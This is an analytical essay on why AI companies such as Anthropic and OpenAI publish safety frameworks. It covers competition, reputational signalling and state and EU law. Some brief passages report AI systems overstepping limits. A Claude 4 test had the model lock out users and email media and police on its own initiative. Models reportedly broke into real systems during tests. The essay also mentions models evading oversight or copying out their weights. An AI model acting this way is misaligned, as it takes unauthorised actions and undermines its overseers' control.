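In a race to the top, the leader should also have to respond when a competitor overtakes it. Anthropic added a promise of this kind, called "general upleveling", in February 2026. The promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces the risks Anthropic prioritises significantly better than Anthropic's own equivalent, and if Anthropic can adopt that safeguard at a cost or effort comparable to or lower than the competitor's. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to meet or exceed the competitor's standard, but it will not necessarily delay a model while it does so. The wording was the same in July.

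Two stronger promises in the same appendix do include delay, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those beyond the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The upleveling clause has no capability requirement, so it could matter much sooner.

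Williams and Freund welcome the clause and want other companies to copy it. If a competitor publishes a better safeguard, with evidence that it works and a figure for its cost, the clause gives Anthropic a reason to adopt it that would not exist if the competitor kept the safeguard secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to be sure which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. The appendix does not say who will make the comparison or require Anthropic to publish it.

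OpenAI's new monitoring illustrates the difficulty. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had made token-level monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) The figure would help Anthropic judge whether it could spare the computing for something similar. But Anthropic would also need to know how much risk the monitoring removes, and whether its own system for recording and analysing internal AI development already provides the same protection.

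### When the first company loosens its rules

Companies that copy a strict policy may also copy a looser one. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, especially those on pausing. A competitor could drop its promise to pause and cite Anthropic's reasons, without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports or Roadmap.

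Karnofsky answers that little would be lost. He does not believe that such a policy would lead any leading AI company to slow down significantly on its own, and he thinks a company that made the promise only to look good would abandon it once it became a serious burden. He thinks waiting until then would send a worse signal, because other developers would learn that companies scrap their commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. His argument is weaker for a company that might have kept at least part of its promise to avoid the embarrassment of breaking it.

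The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk did not increase. This was ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, so OpenAI was not following Anthropic's example when it made its rules depend on what competitors did.

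The idea that companies are relaxing their standards together does not fully explain OpenAI's conduct since February. OpenAI's May compliance framework is, by its own description, focused on specific regulatory obligations, which suggests that the company was responding to the law rather than to Anthropic. In August it tightened several practices, adding monitoring throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI described this as part of a broader tightening as its models became more capable.

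OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups. That could weaken oversight or just move it. OpenAI's rewritten framework, once published, will be better evidence of whether its commitments have loosened. So far, OpenAI's own incidents and the abilities of its new models explain the changes better than Anthropic's example does.

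The same episode may show that disclosure can spread. According to Axios, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's disclosure may have made it harder for Anthropic to stay silent, or may simply have shown Anthropic's staff what to look for. Either effect would be a benefit of publication, but only the first would be a result of competitive pressure.

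### What a standard-setter would disclose

A company that wants others to copy it should publish what they need to do so, including the wording of its thresholds, its test methods, the design of its safeguards, and what the safeguards cost to run. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 fit this description. Anthropic published them partly to help organisations working on similar systems. The plans covered classifiers and a long list of security controls, which is much more than a company would need to publish if it only wanted to look responsible.

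A company that publishes its framework to set a standard for rivals has less reason to report its own lapses, except where others could learn from them. It may even prefer to hide a failure that makes its standard look impractical. This explanation differs most on this point from the accountability view, which predicts that a company will disclose a lapse because the lapse broke a rule, whether or not competitors could learn from it.

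A company that wants to set a standard would also want its results to be easy to compare, so it should use common definitions where it can and explain where its own differ. It should publish early enough for competitors to act. When it relaxes a rule, it should explain why, so that competitors don't copy the change without its conditions. Disclosure is harder when a safeguard's details would help attackers or give away a commercial advantage. Withholding those details makes the company's best protections harder to copy, even if it sincerely wants everyone to have them.

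## The view that publication is a signal to customers, staff and investors

A developer can gain from publishing a safety framework even if no rival copies it. Businesses may prefer a careful supplier, researchers may want a careful employer, and investors may fear losing their money in a disaster. None of them can easily see from outside how careful a company is. The market explanation is that a developer publishes a framework to convince them that it is careful.

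A careless company would also like to convince customers, staff and investors that it is careful, and it can publish a document with much the same wording as a careful company's. Readers therefore need some reason to think that a careless company would not have published the document they are reading. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Applicants can do something visible, such as getting a degree, and the employer can pay more to those who do. Spence showed that a degree separates good applicants from poor ones only if the good ones find it easier to get. Otherwise everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing from it. A costly signal is an act that people believe because imitating it would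 not be worthwhile for anyone without the claimed quality.

His numerical example has two groups of workers, who produce 1 and 2. An amount of education y costs the first group y and the second group y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't get the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, a less productive worker would be left with 0.5 after studying, compared with 1 otherwise, while a more productive worker gets 1.25 by studying. Every hire then confirms the employer's belief that educated people produce more, although in this example the education has made nobody more productive.

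Spence points out that applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, a company might adopt a precaution because its staff believe in it and still impress customers. But employers in Spence's model learn how good workers are after hiring them, and can correct mistaken beliefs. A customer of an AI company may never find out how careful the company was, because a careless company can go for years without causing a catastrophe.

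Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both. The sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into, and can convey more when the two sides want similar things. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that the receiver can learn nothing from the message if the sender wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth is. Careful and careless developers both want the customer to buy, so a customer learns nothing from a developer's claim to take safety seriously. A developer's warning about a flaw in the customer's own software is more believable, since both usually want the flaw fixed.

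*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure, where people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them, at the other. Developers' published documents fall at different points in between. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat some of the tests in its system card, but nobody can verify a promise about a future model when the company makes it.

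### A pledge that the company can rewrite

In an invented example, two firms, one careful and one careless, are each deciding whether to publish a pledge to hold back dangerous models until they have adequate safeguards. Readers cannot tell the firms apart, and a firm gains 5 if they believe it is careful. Keeping the pledge would cost the careful firm 2, because it would have taken most of the precautions anyway. It would cost the careless firm 8, because that firm would have to build safeguards from scratch and delay products it wanted to sell.

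| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from being believed | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of keeping the pledge | 2 | 8 |
| Net result if the firm must keep its pledge | +3 | −3 |
| Net result if it can rewrite the pledge for 0.5 | +4.5 | +4.5 |

If firms must keep their pledges, only the careful firm publishes, and readers are right to trust it. But both firms publish if rewriting a pledge loses them only 0.5. Readers eventually realise this and stop treating the pledge as proof. Suppose they know that half of all firms are careful, and value a firm that might be either at 2.5. Each firm still gains 2 by publishing, while a firm that published nothing would look careless and get nothing. Both therefore keep publishing, and readers can't tell from the pledge which firm is careful. The careless firm is sure to stay out only if rewriting would lose it at least 5, the full value of a good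 reputation.

The example leaves out time. A promise about dangerous models barely constrains a company while its models are weak, so a careless company could have made one in 2023 as easily as a careful one. Readers learn more once the promise becomes hard to keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, claims in a passage quoted by Zvi that every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive later went back on it when the time came. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind in order to sell to Google with an ethics board.

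When Anthropic rewrote its pledge in February 2026, it lost the trust of some close followers and got bad press. The Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", and most mainstream coverage was similar, according to Zvi. Anthropic could answer that its policy had always allowed revisions. About three months later, it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing. The rewrite clearly hurt Anthropic, but there is no sign that the company lost anything close to the full value of its reputation.

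A company that repeatedly addresses the same audience has more to lose by misleading it. Spence chose to study job seekers partly because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. In his account, the cost of the signal replaces the reputation that a more prominent participant would have to protect. AI developers are few, prominent and constantly recruiting, so they should be able to rely on reputation more than a job seeker can. But that reputation may weaken over time. Ruben Bloom, another of the critics Zvi quotes, says that Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company would not advance the frontier of AI, and that when this changed, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has now changed as well.

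Punishment could also make pledges more credible. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can promise one another to work safely. Those that refuse are free to take risks, but those that promise and then take risks can face sanctions from the other party or an outside institution. In the invented example, sanctions would mean that a developer loses more than 0.5 by going back on its pledge. The model assumes somebody can recognise a breach, which is much easier if a company breaks its rule than if it amends the rule first.

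A developer can also send signals other than promises. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging a company's trustworthiness by its ordinary conduct and by practices such as using model cards or allowing audits. Audits fit Spence's condition well, because an auditor is likely to find more embarrassing problems at a careless company. Anthropic's October agreement with METR is a signal of this kind. A careless company could easily copy Anthropic's written policy, but it would have much more to fear from an agreement like this.

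### Which audiences respond to a reputation for safety

The evidence is strongest for recruits. After the February rewrite, the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of using the old commitments to attract people worried about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, replied that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He also conceded that in 2023 and 2024 many employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that in hindsight he was among those who had acted poorly. Zvi reproduces the exchange. Thomas's admission is informative because it reflected badly on him and his employer.

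Some AI researchers will give up a lot of money over safety. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably also gave up millions, according to Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. A company that employs people like this has good reason to care whether they think it is responsible, although neither case shows that a framework attracted or lost anyone. Staff are also the audience most like the employer in Spence's model, because they find out what the company is really like after they join.

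Evidence about business customers is much harder to find. There seems to be no public case of a company choosing an AI supplier because of its safety framework. The incentive to do so is weak, because a catastrophe would harm everyone, and a customer who paid extra for a safer supplier would receive only a tiny part of the benefit. Customers do have their own reasons to avoid models that leak data or run unauthorised tasks, and a supplier that prevents catastrophes may also be good at preventing these problems. Serazio, a professor of communication, reports in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that themes in more than seventy television commercials for AI included empowerment and efficiency, which are ordinary benefits of a useful product.

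The evidence on investors is no better. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible that Anthropic had used its commitments to raise money from safety-conscious investors, but he could not confirm it. Thomas declined to comment on fundraising, except to point out that the company's first large round came well before the policy. An investor might see a strict framework as protection against a ruinous accident, or as a sign that the company will be slow to sell its best models. Companies preparing to go public may also disclose risks because of securities law.

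Governments took up the idea of frameworks at Seoul, but what companies gained from this is disputed. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic used its policy to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider stricter regulation. Thomas says the intention was to make regulation more likely by showing that such commitments worked. Both may be describing the same conversations, since an official could take a working voluntary policy as a model for a law or as evidence that no law was needed.

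Journalists respond quickly, but often to bad news. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described tests in which the model, when told to take initiative, would lock users who were doing wrong out of systems or email the media and the police. Anthropic called this behaviour concerning, but some readers thought it was a feature the company wanted. People who valued the disclosure complained that the press was punishing Anthropic for publishing it. This experience gives a company that wants good press a reason to publish fewer test results.

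### How a danger warning advertises a product

When a company reports that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it also tells people that the model is powerful. Readers worried about AI take this as a warning, while those who want a better product take it to mean that this one is exceptionally good. OpenAI conveyed both messages when it classified Astra as Critical. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the people giving them intend it.

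The commercial value of a warning about a model depends on the type of danger. Finding security flaws requires skill with complex software, and many customers will pay for that skill. Anthropic itself attributed the cybersecurity strength of Claude Mythos Preview directly to the model's coding ability. Fewer customers will pay for a model's skill with pathogens, and a finding that a model deceives its users or sabotages work would have little value as advertising.

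Companies cannot freely exaggerate their models' capabilities. A High classification obliges OpenAI to add safeguards, so exaggerating to attract attention could be expensive. Customers will also notice if a released model is less capable than the company claimed. They cannot check a model that only the company and a few partners can use, so independent tests matter more for such models.

### Claude Mythos Preview

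Anthropic announced such a model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026, after a data leak had revealed it in March. Anthropic said it had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in critical infrastructure. It offered the model only to participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers could use them. Participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

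Willison, an independent software developer, quotes the part of the announcement where Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's eventual goal was to let users safely deploy models of the same class at scale, but it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the models' most dangerous outputs. Willison could not use Mythos Preview himself, but he found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off.

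Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing based on fear in an interview with the podcast Core Memory, which HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* relays from Business Insider. He compared the company to someone who announces that he has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, provided he picks you as a customer. Altman also suggested that fear is an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would be legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

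Altman competes with Anthropic and has used similar language. In 2015, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His record and commercial interest are reasons to treat his criticism with caution, but they do not show that he was wrong about Mythos. Offering early access to large companies can be both a sensible precaution and excellent marketing.

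In his On my Om post *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik raises a different objection. In Greek, a *mythos* was a story that people accepted without checking, in contrast to *logos*, or reasoned argument. Malik thinks the name Anthropic chose for its model, Mythos, fits the way the company asks the public to receive its claims. His reading of the name is not evidence about the model, but most people did have to take Anthropic's word for what Mythos could do.

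Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was a step up in a field where performance was already improving fast. The institute had been testing models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with its predecessors. Mythos solved 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that it was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so these results don't show how the model would do against a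 well-protected company.

The tests supported Anthropic's main factual claim but could not settle why it had restricted the model. *That Mythos moment*, a note by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, observes that judging the company's motives was never the institute's task. The results even strengthened the commercial case for buying more AI. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports Drew Breunig's observation that the model did better the more tokens the testers spent. A defender may therefore have to spend more on finding flaws than an attacker will spend on exploiting them. If so, a true warning from an independent tester gives companies a reason to become large customers of Anthropic, which issued the original warning.

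Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* sets out another argument made by sceptics, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. This suggests that Anthropic may have overestimated the danger of a public release, or at least that its lead was short. It does not show that the capabilities were imaginary. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and later found that both models had substantially exceeded that pace. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that nobody yet knew whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

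On 9 June, about nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) stressed how quickly the company had moved from saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient to launching publicly. The release also came just over a week after the confidential stock-market filing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The timing would suit a company that wanted attention before a share sale, but it is also consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that it would release models like this once it had better safeguards. Outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards or the planned share sale determined the date.

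In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic defended the programme by explaining whom it had let in. It says many of the new partners are businesses or non-profits whose code many other organisations depend on, and estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A company that cared only about sales would probably have chosen differently, since a non-profit that maintains widely used software is unlikely to spend much. But the first partners included Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, which any supplier would be glad to have.

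OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it briefly withheld its language model GPT-2, as the blog post *Claude Mythos Preview* recalls. Alexander describes Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI then, as constantly insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release. GPT-2 is trivial compared with today's models, and people who remember the episode may discount later warnings because of it. Mythos differed in that a government body had tested the model and published its results within days.

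### The charge of safety-washing

Critics accuse a company of "safety-washing" when it tries to look cautious to improve its image but changes little of what it does. People who worry about AI use the term, modelled on the environmental accusation of "greenwashing", against companies that claim to share their worries. The forum post *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* treats it as a familiar problem. Applied to frameworks, the charge is that companies get recruits, goodwill and lighter regulation in return for promises they can rewrite. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whom Zvi quotes on the February rewrite, concludes that self-regulation "is and has always been a farce".

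Thomas's concession supports the charge that Anthropic benefited because its commitments seemed stronger than they were. The further charge that nothing changed is hard to reconcile with the costly bioweapon classifiers that Anthropic built to comply with its policy. A framework can therefore be partly safety-washing and still lead to real precautions.

Some critics go further and say the companies invented or inflated the danger to promote their products. Alexander replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere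 about the risk. It has less bearing on whether a particular announcement was accurate, or whether someone sincere also saw that it would help sell products.

The more important reply is that a company can publish a true and useful fact for selfish reasons. Whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from announcing Mythos, the AI Security Institute's tests showed a real advance in the model's ability to attack computer systems, and defenders could act on that information. Serazio accepts much of this, since he argues that the warnings can be accurate and still work as advertising. Someone who dismisses a test result because the company profits from it may be ignoring a real danger.

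This reply works best for claims that outsiders can check. Even then, a company's motives affect which facts it publishes, and true statements can mislead if it leaves out unflattering facts. Motives also matter when the company asks for trust on something only it can see, such as the quality of its internal safeguards. A company's interest in a claim justifies asking for independent evidence, but it does little to show that the claim is false.

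### What a company would publish to improve its reputation

If developers publish mainly for their reputation, they would probably publicise facts that make them look capable or careful. They would announce crossed cybersecurity thresholds early and prominently, because these advertise the model's capabilities. They would probably be slower to report failed safeguards, evidence of misalignment and badly run tests, though they can hide less if readers treat silence as bad news. They would also hold back details that would help a rival.

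If publication is a signal, its content should depend on the audience. A company competing for safety-minded researchers should publish detailed commitments and research, while one that sells mainly to businesses should concentrate on reliability. Companies should also publish more good news before product launches, hiring drives and share sales. Timing alone would be weak evidence, though, because system cards normally come out at launch for ordinary reasons.

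If publication is a signal, careful companies should look for disclosures that careless ones would be reluctant to imitate. They might invite auditors who can publish without permission, release results that outsiders can reproduce, or make their rules hard to weaken. Careless companies should prefer broad statements of principle and reserve the right to change them. If all the leading developers published similar documents and none accepted outside checks, readers could not tell from the documents which companies were careful.

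Anthropic's August disclosure of the gap in its bioweapon classifiers does not fit this explanation well, because it embarrassed the company and did not advertise the model. Anthropic may have expected that admitting a lapse would make its other statements more believable, which is the sort of investment in reputation that Spence had in mind. But if every embarrassing disclosure counts as such an investment, no disclosure could be evidence against the market explanation. A fairer test is whether companies also report lapses when they are unlikely to be praised for honesty and nobody else was about to find out.

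## The view that law, present or expected, drives publication

A company that doesn't care about its rivals' standards or its own reputation may still publish a safety framework because the law requires one. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish one. A company may also publish before any law requires it, either so that a coming law will resemble what it already does or because it hopes voluntary safeguards will persuade legislators to pass a milder law or none at all.

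A legal duty may explain why companies keep publishing frameworks, and why Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a second one. The first frameworks appeared more than two years before California's law took effect, so a legal duty cannot explain them.

### What the laws require

The California, New York and Illinois laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The European Union's AI Act has a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

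| Law | What a large developer must publish | Starting date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A framework, and a report on each new frontier model with summaries of its risk assessments | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, with the framework described "in detail" | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
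| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus the redacted report of a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, for signatories of the Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

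Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally.

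The legislature let each company decide where to put its thresholds and which safeguards are good enough. But a company must then comply with what it has written, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change, so the public may hear of a change only after it has taken effect.

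A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Frontier developers with less revenue need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

Developers send other reports only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual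 report of anonymised, aggregated information on incidents.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and an agreed rewrite on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The rewrite adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

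Much of the new text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's law word for word. But the act gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations. The office may consider requiring companies to publish more, so companies' duties in New York could grow without another vote in the legislature.

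*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but the law does not require the auditor to assess whether the thresholds are in the right place.

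Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's framework and audit duties begin a year after the rest of it. The law sets no later date for reports on new models, so these appear to be due from January 2027. The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the leading developers will offer their models in all three states.

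In Europe the AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this a strong incentive to sign. Companies with models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

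The EU combines the largest fines with the weakest duty to publish, and its AI Office can ask for much more than the public will see. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards ready for the office. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, including one in which the model copies its own weights out of secure storage. They must publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish even a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.

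The code's signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not among the signatories. Mistral AI, which signed the Seoul commitments but had no qualifying framework in METR's older index, has signed the code. If any of its models count as posing systemic risk, Mistral will have produced a framework because of the law after a voluntary commitment did not lead to one, though perhaps mainly for the AI Office to read.

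The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large", and a far smaller share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. A lawsuit by an attorney general might hurt more, because it could make internal documents public.

### Two frameworks from the same company

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with California's SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework the following May, nearly five months after the law took effect.

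OpenAI's two frameworks share much of their technical content. The compliance document has three tiers for chemical and biological risk, and the second repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. Its top cybersecurity tier closely follows the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical.

The promises differ more. The compliance document has no equivalent to the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model. It covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that they get around human oversight. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but decides for itself what is acceptable. The document also omits the Preparedness Framework's escape clause for cases where a rival lacks comparable protections.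 OpenAI has less need of that clause here because it promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

The compliance document goes further in other ways. It has tiers for loss of control, based on how well a model can work alone and hide what it is doing, although OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. It names the subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and Europe, and commits OpenAI to reviewing the document at least every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days. OpenAI's legal staff oversee the updates. These provisions closely match the legal requirements.

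Anthropic describes its compliance framework as covering cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and express the company's view of best practice, even where that view "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, which helps explain Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The Roadmap, the public Risk Reports and the promise to match a rival's better safeguards come from the voluntary policy.

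The split may also protect the companies legally. Under SB 53, California can penalise a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. If OpenAI broke a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that it had complied with the law. SB 53 would still prohibit it from making materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also specifically prohibits large developers from misleading the public about compliance with their frameworks, much as Anthropic had proposed in 2025.

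Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made its stricter framework the legal one, though a company that cared above all about being accountable could have. There are respectable reasons for this. OpenAI points out that its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on a computing threshold. If Anthropic could be sued for finishing an evaluation three days late, it would probably remove the deadline.

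Legal duty explains the compliance frameworks well, but it does not explain why both companies kept their voluntary ones. A company that published only because the law required it could have withdrawn its voluntary framework once it had a compliance document. Anthropic even began promising regular Risk Reports and a Roadmap less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

### Self-regulation as a way to avoid a law

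In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled why companies restrain themselves before anyone forces them to. In their model, companies first choose how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. The public then decides whether to organise and campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If it does, the two sides compete to influence the rules.

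Put simply, the public won't campaign if

benefit of the voluntary safeguards ≥ benefit of the expected law − cost of campaigning.

Suppose a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public 4 (the numbers are invented). Companies can prevent the campaign by offering safeguards worth 6. If the campaign would cost 7, they need to offer only 3. In both cases the companies do less than the law would have required, but the public may be no worse off because it avoids the cost of the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which companies and the public both gain.

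They also found that releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups. The theory predicts this if companies respond to the threat of regulation, but neighbours and customers in those states may also have put pressure on companies directly.

The theory fits AI frameworks imperfectly. In the model, the public benefits from actual cuts in pollution, but an AI company may be able to reassure legislators with a promise about future models, then rewrite it once they have turned to other issues. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the voluntary safeguards are worth, which makes it hard to judge whether a law would be better.

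After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care, whose members promised to follow common codes on safety and the environment. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members had become cleaner. They used the toxic emissions that facilities reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its harmfulness, and compared facilities of similar size in the same industry.

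Companies with relatively high pollution were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found some evidence that they improved more slowly. This was probably because membership improved a company's image whether or not the company changed anything, since the association had no effective way to punish members that did little. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The result still counts against the idea that an industry code will raise standards without penalties or outside checks.

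King and Lenox could do the study only because a federal law, passed after Bhopal, made facilities report their emissions. No comparable public measure exists for AI. SB 53 requires incident reports but keeps them confidential, so a researcher could not use them to compare companies that signed a voluntary code with those that didn't.

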